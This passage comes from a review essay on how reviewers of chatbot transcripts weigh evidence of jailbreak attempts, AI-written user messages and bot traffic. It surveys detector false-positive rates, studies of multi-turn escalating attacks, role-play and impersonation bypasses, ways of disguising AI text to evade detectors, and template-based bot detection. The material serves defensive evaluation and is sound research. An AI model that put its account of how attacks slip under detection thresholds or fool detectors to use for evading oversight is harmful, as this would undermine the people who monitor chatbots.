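against security-related prompts from public collections: 0.987 / 0.314 ≈ 3

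A detector's flag would be strong evidence of an attack if the alternative were someone asking for a recipe, but fairly weak evidence if it were someone asking how chatbots defend themselves. A reviewer who relies on "80", or an equivalent figure, from a detector's documentation may be using it to judge people it doesn't apply to.

Simple keyword rules did even worse. Shire and Kim wrote rules to match phrases associated with overriding instructions, extracting hidden instructions, role play and disguised text. The rules matched 3.5% of the attacks in the standard test and 22.9% of the harmless security-related prompts. The match rate was more than six times as high for these harmless prompts, probably because people who discuss attacks name them openly and attackers often don't.

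Formatting made false positives even more common. When Shire and Kim wrapped some of the harmless security-related prompts in a data format, buried them in other text, or added an official-looking prefix, their best detector flagged 81% of them. Innocent users can make these changes by accident, for instance by pasting a whole email with its headers and signature into the chat. But the original prompts were already difficult to classify, so 81% isn't an estimate of how often a detector would flag pasted emails in general.

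Moving the detector's threshold didn't solve the problem. In the run the researchers examined, nearly a third of the harmless security-related prompts scored 0.9 or more out of 1, so these mistakes were confident rather than borderline. A high score is therefore a weak reason for a reviewer to stop reading a flagged conversation.

People found the same prompts much easier to classify. Two annotators, one of them Shire, independently labelled a sample of 200 prompts as benign or not and agreed on 199. That is a good reason to have a person read what the detector flags. It doesn't show that people would catch attacks, because the sample contained almost none, and agreement about harm was much lower on the mixed prompts discussed in the previous section.

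### Ordinary users and test prompts

False alarms are much rarer on general traffic than these tests might suggest. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) reports rates between 0.1% and 2.2% for four systems on a general set of harmless prompts. They are more common, however, on harmless prompts that resemble unsafe requests. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) describes two defences that caused a chatbot to refuse fewer than 1% of ordinary reasoning, mathematics and coding questions, but raised its refusal rate by 8 and 16 percentage points on XSTest, a set designed to contain such prompts. The innocent users who reach a reviewer will therefore tend to be those who write about sensitive subjects, and their transcripts will look more suspicious than those of innocent users in general.

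Real users write less neatly than the people who compile test sets, so a detector calibrated on tidy prompts can flag many harmless ones. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) studied detectors that look for signs of a jailbreak in a language model's internal calculations. They set each detector's threshold to flag 5% of the prompts in Dolly, a tidy collection of instructions, then tested the detectors on harmless prompts from two collections of real chatbot use. One detector, MTK, flagged between 12% and 27% of these, depending on which language model it was monitoring. Removing prompts with explicit jailbreak wording from one of the two collections made little difference.

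Tehabsim and colleagues brought MTK's false positive rate back to about 5% by setting the threshold using real users' prompts, but MTK then missed many more attacks. For one family of jailbreaks against Llama-2, it caught only 11% of the attacks despite an AUROC of 0.94, because most of them scored higher than most harmless prompts but just below the threshold. When the researchers let the false positive rate rise from 5.4% to 7.6%, MTK caught every attack in this family. A reviewer therefore learns rather little from the absence of a flag, since a small change in the threshold can decide whether a whole family of attacks gets through.

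### Dialect and second languages

Someone writing in a second language may reword a request several times, choose an unexpectedly blunt verb or paste in a machine translation with odd formatting. Reviewers may mistake this for an attack, but the available evidence on how often that happens comes from other settings.

*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) reviews research on social media, including a study in which models trained on popular hate-speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English. Human annotators labelled fewer of these tweets offensive when told the likely dialect. *Not Safe for All* (2026) tested safety filters for image generators on prompts translated into five dialects of English. One filter flagged too many harmless prompts in African American English, and another missed harmful prompts in the same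 dialect. *AfriGuard* (2026) found that many guard models classify prompts in African languages poorly.

None of these studies concerns people who review chatbot transcripts, and none measures errors on English written as a second language. Still, the tweet study suggests an easy precaution, which is to tell reviewers when a user probably writes in another dialect or language. It is unclear whether this would make chat reviewers more accurate or only more lenient.

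### Two million conversations

If people wrote jailbreaks in a recognizably different way, the difference should show up in a large enough collection of conversations. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian, 2025) combines about 2.2 million conversations from six public datasets. Most came from WildChat and LMSYS, two collections of general chatbot use. Others came from ShareGPT, a site where people posted their ChatGPT conversations, and from two DEF CON hacker conference events in which participants attacked chatbots to find weaknesses (red-teaming).

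The researchers expected jailbreaks to be more complicated than normal use. They measured users' messages in a sample of 103,981 conversations in a dozen ways, including length, variety of vocabulary, readability, how well the text compresses (repetitive text compresses more), how well a language model can predict it, and how closely each message follows from the last.

They compared groups using Cliff's delta, which is easy to convert into the AUROC used earlier:

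δ = P(first group scores higher) − P(second group scores higher)

AUROC = (1 + δ) / 2

The average delta over 36 comparisons was 0.016, equivalent to an AUROC of 0.508, or almost exactly chance. Only three of the 36 deltas were bigger than 0.15 in either direction, so the low average didn't come from large differences cancelling out. The largest was 0.20, for the difference in length between successful jailbreaks and normal conversations. Someone who saw one of each and had to tell them apart by length alone would be right about 60% of the time. The difference in length between the two DEF CON events was more than twice as large, so length varied more with the occasion than with the jailbreak label.

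The study's weak point is how it labels jailbreaks. Creo and colleagues counted a conversation as a jailbreak attempt if a toxicity classifier scored the user's side above 0.5, "regardless of user intent", and as a successful one if the chatbot's side also scored above 0.5. By this rule, a customer who swears at the pharmacy's chatbot counts as attempting a jailbreak, while an impostor who politely asks for someone else's prescription does not. The researchers reasonably chose this rule because intent is hard to measure at this scale, but it puts real jailbreaks in both groups, which makes the groups look more alike. The overlap is good evidence that complexity doesn't reveal toxic conversations, but much weaker evidence that it doesn't reveal jailbreaks. It also has little bearing on whether a reader could recognize a jailbreak from its content.

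The researchers also read a sample of the conversations from ShareGPT and the DEF CON events. Most were not jailbreak attempts. People were asking general-knowledge questions or testing what the chatbot could do. The researchers thought this was probably preparation for a later attempt, but it could just as well have been curiosity. Although they give no count, their observation suggests that outside information, such as where a conversation took place, may not settle a case, because even conversations from events held for attacking chatbots usually weren't attacks.

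### Why people attempt jailbreaks

Even if a reviewer correctly concludes that a user attempted a jailbreak, the user's purpose is still unknown. Research on motives suggests that it is often harmless.

Grosse and Ebert drew their 906 respondents from a sample of 3,270 UK adults that closely matched the population in age, gender and ethnicity. Of the 906, 231 said they had tried to get refused output. Exploring the chatbot's capabilities and limits was a motive for 14.2% of all 906 respondents, entertainment for 13.4%, and wanting specific information for 13.2%. Each motive applied to slightly more than half of the 231, and many gave more than one.

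The three motives listed in the questionnaire didn't include causing harm. "Seeking specific information" also covers both a carer asking whether her mother's tablets are ready and an impostor asking what a neighbour is taking. The survey therefore can't show how common harmful jailbreaks are.

For *Summon a Demon and Bind It* (2023), Inie, Stray and Derczynski interviewed 28 people who attacked chatbots. The interviews took place in December 2022 and January 2023, just after ChatGPT appeared. The interviewees included professors, software engineers, an artist and someone who did inventory at a cannabis farm. Their main motives were curiosity and fun, along with some concern about the harm that chatbots might do. They also used chatbots for ordinary purposes, such as finding recipes, and the researchers found no clear line between normal and adversarial use.

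All the interviewees denied wanting to do harm, but Inie and colleagues point out that people were unlikely to confess to crimes in an interview. They had also recruited people who discussed their attacks openly online, then asked them to suggest others. People trying to steal medical records don't usually post about it, so the sample probably missed attackers like them. The interviews are good evidence that curious attackers exist and can be very persistent, but not that they outnumber malicious ones.

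The likelihood ratio makes it possible to put a limit on what a jailbreak attempt shows. For the question of whether the user had a harmful aim, the ratio is:

P(attempt | harmful aim) / P(attempt | harmless aim)

The ratio is the rate at which malicious users attempt a jailbreak after a refusal, divided by the rate for harmless users. If harmless users make an attempt after one refusal in three (an invented figure), the ratio can't exceed 3, even if every malicious user makes one. It will be lower if some malicious users give up or go elsewhere. It could be much higher at a service where harmless users hardly ever push back, such as a chatbot for booking parcel collections. It is probably close to 1 on a platform for interactive fiction.

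What a user asked for is often better evidence of their purpose than how they tried to get it. The survey respondent who wanted a gory scene for a book might use the same trick as someone who wants a stranger's address. A reviewer should therefore record the request separately from the attempt.

### Does the course of a conversation reveal an attack?

This evidence about wording could be irrelevant if reviewers can identify attacks by how they develop. An attacker who wants a particular forbidden answer has to steer the conversation towards it, whereas a curious user may wander. If that difference is measurable, a reviewer with the whole transcript should do much better than a detector that looks for suspicious words.

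Ozmen and Majumdar (2026) set out to measure this in *PsychoPass*, a working paper from the Indian Institute of Management Bangalore. They used a language model to attack four models, including a copy of itself. Each attack started innocently and escalated over at most eight turns, and a different one of the four target models judged whether it had succeeded. About 70% of the resulting 7,525 conversations were successful attacks.

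The researchers converted each message into a point in a mathematical space, so that a conversation became a path. They then measured the path's total length, the distance between its start and end, how long it kept going in the same direction, and when any sudden jumps occurred. Two simple classifiers used these measurements to predict whether the attack had succeeded, and reached an AUROC of 0.99.

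This was almost entirely an effect of conversation length. Failed attacks always ran to the eight-turn limit, while successful ones stopped after 3.3 turns on average, so a classifier could do very well just by estimating the number of turns. To remove this effect, Ozmen and Majumdar kept only the 2,926 conversations with at least six turns and used the first six turns of each. The AUROC fell to between 0.65 and 0.70. The best version caught 68% of the successful attacks. Of the attacks it marked as successful, 32% had succeeded, compared with 22% of all attacks in this group. Its false positive rate was therefore about 40%, and its likelihood ratio about 1.7.

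The measurements still contained some information early on, with an AUROC of 0.61 from the first two turns alone. Llama Guard 4, which checks for harmful content, reached only 0.57 with all six turns and was at chance with four. The early signal is interesting if the aim is to stop an attack before it works.

A more basic limitation for a reviewer is that the study contains no innocent conversations. Both groups are attacks, so the AUROC measures how well the classifiers separate successful attacks from failed ones. The false positives in the calculation above are therefore failed attacks rather than wrongly accused customers. The paper presents its results as a fingerprint of adversarial conversations, but this data can't show whether a carer's conversation would have the same fingerprint.

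The conversations also differ from the ones a reviewer sees. When the target model refused, the attacking program could withdraw its message and try a different one, and the researchers left the withdrawn exchanges out of the record, so the refusals and rewordings that make the pharmacy transcript look suspicious would mostly be missing. A program wrote all the attacks, and it used only one method. The test of TRACE described in the previous section did include innocent conversations, but mostly on harmless subjects. Neither study therefore compares attacks with innocent conversations about the same sensitive subject, which is the comparison that matters most.

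The strongest evidence that attacks are recognizable comes from single prompts. Hawkins and colleagues trained a classifier on 1,483 jailbreak prompts and 13,735 others, and it missed only 1.7% of the jailbreaks in repeated tests. They then tested it on unfamiliar kinds of jailbreak by removing one type at a time from the training data and testing on that type alone. The classifier missed none of the prompts in two types, 4% in two others, and 8% of those that made a moral argument for breaking the rules. Its overall accuracy stayed at 99% or more, so it can't have raised many false alarms.

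The held-out types may have been more familiar than this suggests. Another classifier had assigned most of the type labels, and the researchers say only that its accuracy was above 80%, so some examples of each type may have remained in the training data under the wrong label. Three of the five types also belong to the same broader family. Shire and Kim's best detector had an F1 score of 0.988 on its own test data but flagged 31% of the harmless security-related prompts from public collections, so a detector that does very well on one collection may do poorly on another.

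Still, jailbreak prompts of the kind people share online seem quite recognizable. Many are long and elaborate, and hardly anyone would write one by accident. If a user pastes one into a chat, the reviewer can be fairly confident that it was a jailbreak attempt, though the user may only have wanted to see whether it worked. Jailbreak attempts are harder to identify when the user wrote every message for that chat, as in the pharmacy case.

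When a user rewords a request, a reviewer can look at what changes from one wording to the next, which none of these studies measured. A person who thinks the chatbot has misunderstood will usually try to be clearer, perhaps by adding the order number or explaining whose prescription it is. Someone trying to get past a rule is more likely to repeat the same request with a different reason, writing first as a relative, then as a pharmacist, then as a character in a story. On this reading, the carer's claim to be staff is an attempted bypass, but her earlier rewordings probably aren't.

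## Telling whether a machine wrote the user's messages

The pharmacy's reviewer may also wonder whether a program wrote the six messages. With only the transcript, the reviewer has to look for signs of a language model in the wording. Experienced readers and good software can now recognize AI-written articles almost without error. Chat messages are far shorter, and the evidence on detecting AI-written ones is more limited and less encouraging.

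### Five readers and 300 articles

Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, had people read 300 non-fiction articles in English, all under 1,000 words, and judge whether a machine wrote each one. Half came from American newspapers and magazines. For each of these, a language model wrote a counterpart with the same title and roughly the same length, so readers couldn't identify the machine-written articles by their subject. Readers received the articles in five batches of 60 and never learned which of their answers were right.

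One of the first five readers edited AI-written text every day and made almost no mistakes. The other four, who didn't use language models for writing, did little better than chance. The researchers then recruited four more people who often used language models for writing, and all four did well on the same batch. On average, the five experienced readers caught 92.7% of the AI articles in that batch and wrongly marked 3.3% of the human ones as AI. The inexperienced readers caught 56.7% and wrongly marked about 52%. An experienced reader's verdict of "AI" therefore had a likelihood ratio of about 28, and an inexperienced reader's about 1.1. The inexperienced readers were nearly as confident, averaging 4.0 out of 5 compared with 4.4 for the experienced readers.

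Only the experienced readers went on to the other four batches. Their results over all 300 articles were these:

| Reader | AI articles caught | Human articles wrongly marked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96.7% | 6.7% |
| 2 | 88.0% | 12.0% |
| 3 | 59.3% | 2.0% |
| 4 | 97.3% | 6.0% |
| 5 | 93.3% | 1.3% |
| Majority of the five | 99.3% | 0% |

The majority vote misclassified one article, which a language model had written. It labeled none of the 150 human articles as machine-written, but with a sample that small, the true false positive rate could still be as high as about 2%.

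A review team is more likely to have one such reader than five, and individual readers could fail badly. Reader 3 caught at least 86% of the AI articles in each of the first three batches, but only 17% of those by o1-pro, a model that came out during the study. This reader took contractions and slang as signs of human writing, and o1-pro used both often. Reader 2 wrongly marked 30% of the human articles in one batch as AI-written.

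The readers explained every verdict. About 53% of the experienced readers' explanations mentioned vocabulary, such as "crucial" and "testament", and 36% mentioned sentence structure, such as a habit of listing exactly three things. Grammar, originality and quotations each came up in about a quarter. The people quoted in AI-written articles tend to sound alike. The inexperienced readers often drew the wrong conclusions from similar features. They treated any fancy word or neutral tone as a sign of AI, and they expected people to write more grammatically than machines, although machines write more grammatically than people.

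The researchers tried to disguise the AI articles in two batches. They put one batch through an extra round of paraphrasing. For the other, they compiled the readers' clues into a guidebook and told o1-pro to write articles that would fool someone using it, a method they called "humanizing". The readers' majority vote was right about all 120 articles in these two batches. Some software did much worse. The commercial detector GPTZero caught every paraphrased article but only 47% of the humanized ones, and one version of the open-source detector Binoculars caught 60% of the paraphrased articles and 7% of the humanized ones.

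### Why other readers do worse

These results look very different from most of the literature. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026) reviewed 30 studies from 2025 and 2026 and found that people were generally near chance. Of 24 results on text, only two were clearly above 50%. That count is probably too low, because Ramos calculated the margins of error from the number of readers rather than the number of judgements. In one study, two people who assessed applications to a physical therapy course recognized AI-written statements with 97% and 99% accuracy, but this method doesn't count their results as clearly above chance because there were only two readers.

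Other work is consistent with the review. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites six experiments in which 4,600 people judged short self-descriptions and were right 50% to 52% of the time. It also cites research in which training raised accuracy only to about 55%. In *Can Humans Tell?*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) report that 1,054 people couldn't distinguish machine-written news fragments from human ones. But about 98% of the fragments were machine-written. If the 2,318 judgements were split the same way, only about 46 concerned human writing, which leaves very few for comparison.

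Loth and colleagues' data on fatigue may be more useful to a review team. Accuracy improved over the first 15 to 20 fragments and declined after about 30, when readers increasingly answered "fake". Half the participants judged 12 fragments or fewer, so this pattern comes from the minority who continued long enough to show it.

Experience probably explains much of the gap, since Russell's inexperienced readers performed near chance on the same articles. Length and genre are likely to matter too. A short self-description has no room for the invented quotations and formulaic ending that an article can contain, and some kinds of writing are formulaic whether a person or a machine writes them.

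Experience with machine-written text also goes out of date. Penn Engineering's *Real or Fake Text?* describes a 2023 study that found people could learn to spot such text by playing a training game. They learned to look for errors of common sense, relevance and logic, but Liam Dugan, one of the researchers, warned that these errors would change as the models did.

Russell's readers saw text from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-pro, all since replaced by newer models. Much of the evidence on current models concerns detection by software. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) asked language models who had written each of some 36,000 documents. The team includes Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, and a researcher from Pangram Labs, which sells a detector. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and the Pangram detector each caught 97% of the fully AI-written texts.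 Of 9,687 human texts in English, Gemini wrongly marked one as AI-written and Pangram none. Two years earlier, GPT-4o was right about the wording of only 55% of a smaller sample. The documents in these tests averaged 751 words, however.

### How short chat messages are

*ThoughtTrace* (2026), a study of real chatbot use, found that the median user message was 13 tokens long, or around ten words. Desai's average document was about 75 times as long. At ten words each, the six messages in the pharmacy case would total 60 words. Many transcripts contain less user text than that. *ShareChat* (2025) reports that the median conversation in the public collections WildChat and LMSYS has one user message and one reply.

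Some users do write at length. *Search Arena* (2025) reports that the average WildChat prompt is more than ten times as long as the average in its own collection of prompts to chatbots that can search the web. A few very long messages can greatly raise an average, though, and many of those probably contain pasted material.

Length matters because likelihood ratios multiply. Suppose that every ten words of AI-written text carry a ratio of 1.2 in favour of AI (an invented figure) and that each ten words give independent evidence:

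60 words of chat: 1.2⁶ ≈ 3

a 750-word article: 1.2⁷⁵ ≈ 870,000

Neighbouring sentences share a style, so the real figure for the article would be much lower. But the sums show how faint traces that are nearly useless in a chat can be obvious in an article. A short message, such as one asking whether a prescription is ready, also lacks several of the clues that Russell's readers used, including quotes from experts.

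### Detectors on passages under 50 words

In the US National Bureau of Economic Research working paper *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) measured how the performance of automatic detectors changes as texts get shorter. They collected 1,992 human passages written before 2020, including reviews, blogs, news, résumés and extracts from novels. Four language models each wrote a matching passage for every human one. About 160 of the human passages, and about as many from each model, had fewer than 50 words.

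The averages below are calculated from the paper's rates for each genre and model:

| Detector | Human text wrongly marked, all lengths | AI text missed, all lengths | Human text wrongly marked, under 50 words | AI text missed, under 50 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.2% | 1.7% |
| GPTZero | 0.7% | 1.4% | 2.4% | 9.5% |
| OriginalityAI | 0.5% | 0.5% | – | – |
| RoBERTa (open source) | 57% | 14% | 38% | 24% |

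Jabarian and Imas left OriginalityAI out of that part of the test because it rejected some of the shortest passages as too short. Declining to classify a ten-word message may be more sensible than classifying it.

The two remaining commercial detectors did surprisingly well on short text. Based on these averages, a GPTZero flag on a passage under 50 words would have a likelihood ratio of nearly 40, and a Pangram flag about 80. Both figures depend on a few errors and vary by genre. GPTZero missed 44% of the short news passages by Claude Opus 4, apparently four out of nine.

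Results would probably be worse on chat. The short passages averaged over 30 words, judging by the fees the paper lists for each passage, which rise with length. That is about three times as long as a typical message. Some passages were also easy to identify. In one example that Jabarian and Imas print, Claude Sonnet 4 was supposed to write a counterpart to a tasteless joke from a blog, but it declined and offered to help with other wordplay. Almost anyone would recognize that reply as a chatbot's, and a user's message would rarely look like it.

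For the main results, the researchers also chose each detector's threshold using the same passages they tested it on. Pangram's best threshold, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.002 for restaurant reviews and 1 for novels. To set a threshold for questions to a pharmacy, a review team would need to test the detector on messages of known authorship.

Disguising the text also affected some detectors much more than others. When Jabarian and Imas ran the AI passages through StealthGPT, a tool for making AI text look human, GPTZero missed between 26% and 77% of them, depending on the genre and the model, while Pangram never missed more than 5%.

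### Judging a conversation from the transcript

A Turing test is more like chat than an article is. Someone exchanges typed messages with an unseen partner and decides whether it is a person or a machine. UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* describes a series of these tests with nearly 500 people. Each questioner chatted with a person and an AI system at the same time and had to say which was which. Questioners judged GPT-4.5 to be the human 73% of the time when its instructions gave it a character to play, and 36% of the time when they did not.

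Reviewers can't question anybody, so their position is more like that of the students in an experiment by Rathi, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans*. The 109 students read transcripts of earlier Turing tests and were right 48.6% of the time. The people who had held those conversations were right 64.8% of the time, although they came from a different population, which may account for some of the difference. The students took the most convincing version of GPT-4 for a human 78% of the time, and real humans only 58% of the time. For that version, the likelihood ratio of the verdict "AI" was:

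0.22 / 0.42 ≈ 0.5

When a student said "AI", the odds that the speaker really was this version of GPT-4 should have fallen by about half.

*Inverse Turing Bench* (Hager, Rathi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether various programs could pick out the conversation between two humans in 557 pairs of transcripts from the San Diego research. GPTZero was right 89% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 78%, compared with 55% for the original questioners. A reviewer usually has only one conversation to judge, and GPTZero's accuracy fell to 77% when it classified conversations one at a time.

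Giving the AI system a character to play lowered the human questioners' accuracy from 69% to 40% and Claude's from 96% to 59%, while GPTZero's stayed about the same. But GPTZero was right in only 59% of the pairs with ELIZA, a 1960s program that builds its replies from simple rules, while Claude was right in all of them. In chat review, a detector trained on language models' prose may well mistake a script that fills names into a fixed sentence for a human, because such a script is closer to ELIZA than to GPT-4.5.

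More text didn't reliably help. Hager and colleagues found no simple relationship between conversation length and accuracy, and Rathi's students did worse on longer transcripts. The students' result may be because the original questioners ended a conversation early once they felt sure, so the short transcripts contained the clearest clues.

The advantage of experience didn't appear in these conversations either. Rathi and colleagues found no link between how often people used chatbots and how accurate they were, and Hager and colleagues report the same for the San Diego data. Russell's readers had a somewhat different kind of experience, in writing and editing with language models. Still, someone who is excellent at spotting AI-written articles may not be good at spotting AI-written chat.

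Other live tests have produced very different figures. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) describes a Finnish test with 36 games, in which 47% of the final verdicts were correct. In the group discussions of *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026), people were right 72% of the time. The AI systems wrote longer messages than people on average, but their short ones looked much like people's. Temtsin's *A Rigorous Turing Test* (2025) set no time limit, and only one participant was fooled. In a small chat study included in Ramos's review, people who knew their partner might be an AI were right 85% of the time, compared with 52% for those who didn't.

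A reviewer looking for a machine has that warning and can take as long as needed. But in all these tests, somebody was asking questions intended to expose a machine, while the pharmacy's chatbot only asked for an order number.

### How simulated users differ from real ones

Developers often test chatbots with simulated users, which are language models instructed to play the customer. Comparing these simulated users with real customers gives the most direct evidence of what AI-written user messages look like.

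According to *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), simulated customers are wordy, uniformly polite and too forthcoming. In one example, the simulated customer opens with a full name, an email address, an order number and a date, while a real customer would just ask for help with a return under "Sarah". *TRACER* (2026) lists why judges recognized simulated users as non-human. For the Gemini and Doubao models, 94% to 99% of cases involved a lack of human imperfections such as typos, filler words and unfinished sentences.

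These differences are often small for any single message. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) found words such as "please" and "thank you" in 39.2% of simulated users' messages and 19.9% of real ones. A polite message therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 2 in favour of a simulated user, though a second one from the same user adds less evidence. The simulated and real users in that study wrote about the same number of words per message, so message length isn't a dependable sign.

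*Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026) tests single messages more directly. A language model scored 998 real WildChat messages, and an AI reconstruction of each, for how much they resembled a user's writing. The real message scored higher in 63.2% of pairs and lower in 11.8%, and the rest were ties. If each tie counts as half, that gives:

0.632 + 0.249 / 2 ≈ 0.76

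This is the same kind of figure as an AUROC, but for matched pairs. It is clearly better than chance but far below what detectors achieve on articles.

Most of these simulators were not built to avoid detection. An attacker who wants AI-written messages to look human can ask the model for lower case, typos and no pleasantries. Some real customers are also polite and well organized, and give their order number in the first message, following the website's instructions.

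### Second-language writers

In 2023, Liang and colleagues tested seven AI-text detectors on essays that non-native speakers had written for the TOEFL, an English exam. The detectors marked more than half of these essays as AI-generated but made almost no mistakes on essays by American eighth-graders, according to *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025). *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) reports that one detector flagged nearly 98% of the TOEFL essays.

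The likely cause was perplexity, a measure of how hard a text's words are for a language model to predict. Many detectors treated low perplexity as a sign of AI, and people with a limited vocabulary tend to choose predictable words. To test this, the researchers had ChatGPT give the TOEFL essays more native-sounding vocabulary. The detectors then flagged far fewer of them, so using AI could help second-language writers avoid being flagged for it. When ChatGPT simplified the American essays, the detectors flagged more of them.

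*Different Time, Different Language* (2026) repeated the comparison in Czech and found that non-native writers' essays were less predictable on average than native speakers', the reverse of the original result. *Style as a Confound* (2026) points out that higher scores for non-native writing may come from its subject, the conventions of a discipline or personal habits rather than from language ability. This applies to the original comparison too, since examination candidates and American schoolchildren differ in more than their first language.

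Current detectors make far fewer false accusations overall, but an average over long documents doesn't show how they treat a particular group's short messages. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) cites a report by Turnitin, which sells detection software to universities. Turnitin found a significant difference between native and non-native writers only in texts under 300 words, the minimum length it recommends. This should reassure a chat reviewer less than it reassured universities, because most users' messages are far shorter than that. The same paper mentions anecdotal reports of both people and detectors mistaking autistic people's writing for AI.

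Human readers could instead misjudge someone who corrects their English with an AI tool, and conclude that a machine wrote the messages. They would be partly right, because the tool would have written some of the wording. Russell's experienced readers treated small errors as signs of a person, so someone who leaves the errors in may be fairly safe with them.

### Writing a message and sending it

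Whether that reader is right depends on what counts as AI writing. Desai and colleagues counted human text as AI prose once a language model had edited it, and the lightest edits in one of their collections changed only about 2% of the words. Pangram marks text as AI-assisted only when the editing passes a threshold. If a carer runs her question through a translation or grammar tool, the two definitions could therefore classify it differently.

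Desai and colleagues also asked separately who had supplied a text's ideas and who had written its prose. In a sample of 860 documents, Claude Fable 5.2 recognized AI-written prose in 96.5% of the texts that came entirely from AI, but in only 81% of those where a model had written or polished a person's ideas. Polished messages, the harder kind to recognize, are probably common among innocent chatbot users.

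Even a correct answer about the wording leaves open who sent the message and why:

| | A person sent it | A program sent it |
|---|---|---|
| **A person wrote it** | A carer types her question; an impostor types a lie | Engineers run saved test messages every night; an attacker's script works through a list of jailbreaks copied from a forum |
| **A language model wrote it** | A customer pastes a translation; an impostor pastes a cover story that a chatbot drafted | A carer's AI assistant asks about an order for her; an attacking program invents new wordings |

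Every combination includes both harmless and hostile people. When people call a conversation "automated", they usually mean the bottom-right combination, but that now includes customers who ask an AI assistant to deal with the pharmacy for them.

With invented figures, it's possible to estimate what a detector's flag would add. Say that 60% of automated conversations contain AI-written messages, with the rest using text that people wrote, and that 15% of the conversations people conduct themselves contain them too. A perfect detector of AI writing would then have a likelihood ratio of 4 for automation. Now use GPTZero's 77% accuracy on single conversations, and assume it is equally accurate on human and AI text:

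P(flag | automated) = 0.60 × 0.77 + 0.40 × 0.23 = 0.554

P(flag | person) = 0.15 × 0.77 + 0.85 × 0.23 = 0.311

The ratio falls to 1.8, which would move a reviewer who started at 50% to about 64%. Finding the same messages in many other sessions would usually be much better evidence of a script. The 1.8 applies only to whether the messages were automated. To judge whether they were part of an attack, the reviewer would also have to know how many of the programs that contact the pharmacy belong to attackers, and how many belong to its own engineers or to customers using an assistant.

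## Telling automated traffic and tests from ordinary use

A program that contacts a chatbot thousands of times tends to repeat itself, so it is much easier to recognize in a large collection of conversations than in a single transcript. Luo, Shen and Wu's *LPDetective* (2025) uses this repetition to find bots. They tested the method mainly on messages to Microsoft's chatbot Bing Copilot.

### How LPDetective finds a template

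Many bots fill a changing item, such as a product name, into a fixed prompt. LPDetective recovers the fixed part, called a template, in four steps:

1. It groups messages by user fingerprint, a set of technical features that can identify a returning user without a login.
2. It measures how much every two messages in a group differ.
3. It merges similar messages into clusters, and stops when the next merger would bring together messages that differ too much.
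4. It keeps the text that the messages in a cluster share, and puts a wildcard where they vary.

The operator can then check new messages against the templates and block the ones that match.

The measure in the second step is based on edit distance, the number of single characters somebody would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one message into the other:

distance = edits needed / length of the longer message

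In one of the paper's examples, three messages cast the chatbot as an Amazon seller planning an advertising campaign. They share their first 73 characters and then name different products: "Bingo G", "Pet U S" and "Lucky C". Each message is 80 characters long. Turning any of these names into another takes six replacements, because only one space stays where it is, so the distance is 6 / 80, or 0.075. The template is the 73 shared characters followed by a wildcard. (Luo and colleagues recommend a cut-off of 0.05, which should have kept these messages apart. Nine of their ten commonest templates also have average distances above 0.05, so the reported figures don't quite fit together.)

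All three messages also lack a space after the same full stop. Somebody retyping the prompt would probably include the space sometimes, but a seller pasting it from a file would leave it out every time. The template is therefore better evidence that somebody reused a text than that a program sent it.

### Results on three collections

The main test used 118,000 messages sent to Bing Copilot on one day in March 2024. Bing's own detection rules labelled 33,294 of them (28.2%) as coming from bots. Judged by those labels, LPDetective caught 93.4% of the bot messages, and 94.6% of the messages it marked were from bots. The paper calls the second figure accuracy, but it is the positive predictive value. These rates imply about 1,800 false positives among the 84,706 human messages, or 2.1%. LPDetective was therefore about 45 times as likely to mark a bot message as a human one (the likelihood ratio).

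A reviewer with one transcript can't apply the method, since it needs messages from many sessions. The pharmacy's six messages can only be compared with one another, and a carer who changes two words at a time may produce messages as similar as a script's. If a script sends one message per session, a single transcript contains no repetition. The reviewer can still compare a single message with templates if somebody has already extracted them from other traffic.

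A reviewer might have an archive of transcripts but not the technical records. Luo and colleagues tested a similar case by leaving out the grouping by fingerprint. The F1 score fell from 0.940 to 0.855, so using the text alone still worked fairly well when there was enough of it.

The labels for Bing Copilot came largely from evidence outside the text. Bing's rules looked for false browser identification, suspicious network addresses, unnatural mouse movements and telltale device characteristics. The result is more convincing because repeated wording identified most of the traffic that these signals had flagged. But it still measures agreement with Bing's rules, so a bot that fooled them would count as a person.

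The other two collections had no such records. Luo and colleagues had 27 engineers label 15,783 messages from WildChat and 28,412 from ChatLog, another collection of ChatGPT conversations, with three engineers judging each message. They labelled 15.8% of the WildChat messages and 14.0% of the ChatLog messages as coming from bots. Their agreement (kappa 0.93) was far higher than the agreement about harmful intent described earlier, but nobody checked their labels against device or account data. If the engineers treated repetition as the mark of a bot, they would have agreed with one another, and with LPDetective, in mistaking a person who pasted the same prompt every day for a bot. The three bot shares also differ too much to give the pharmacy a base rate.

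### Most of the common templates were chores

Luo and colleagues designed LPDetective to stop attackers who flood a chatbot with requests until it slows down or fails. The templates they found look much more ordinary than that kind of attack. The most common one, which matched 1,319 messages, was a request for example sentences translated into modern Chinese. Others were requests to rewrite articles, shorten paragraphs, describe fabrics, list companies in a given industry or write an attractive introduction to a place.

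Some of these may not have come from programs. One template contains the words "Not answered" and "Not flagged", which look like text students pasted from an online quiz page. Another asks for an answer in 20 points with a conclusion and a "way forward", and could come from someone practising for an exam. The paper also describes a "verb query bot" that asked for phrasal verbs one letter at a time, but a language teacher making a word list might do the same.

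The ten most common templates matched 2,436 messages, equal to about 7% of the messages labelled as coming from bots, so most of the automated traffic must have used rarer templates. Some of the templates concerned pornography or gambling. The paper doesn't report how many templates were meant to get around the chatbot's rules.

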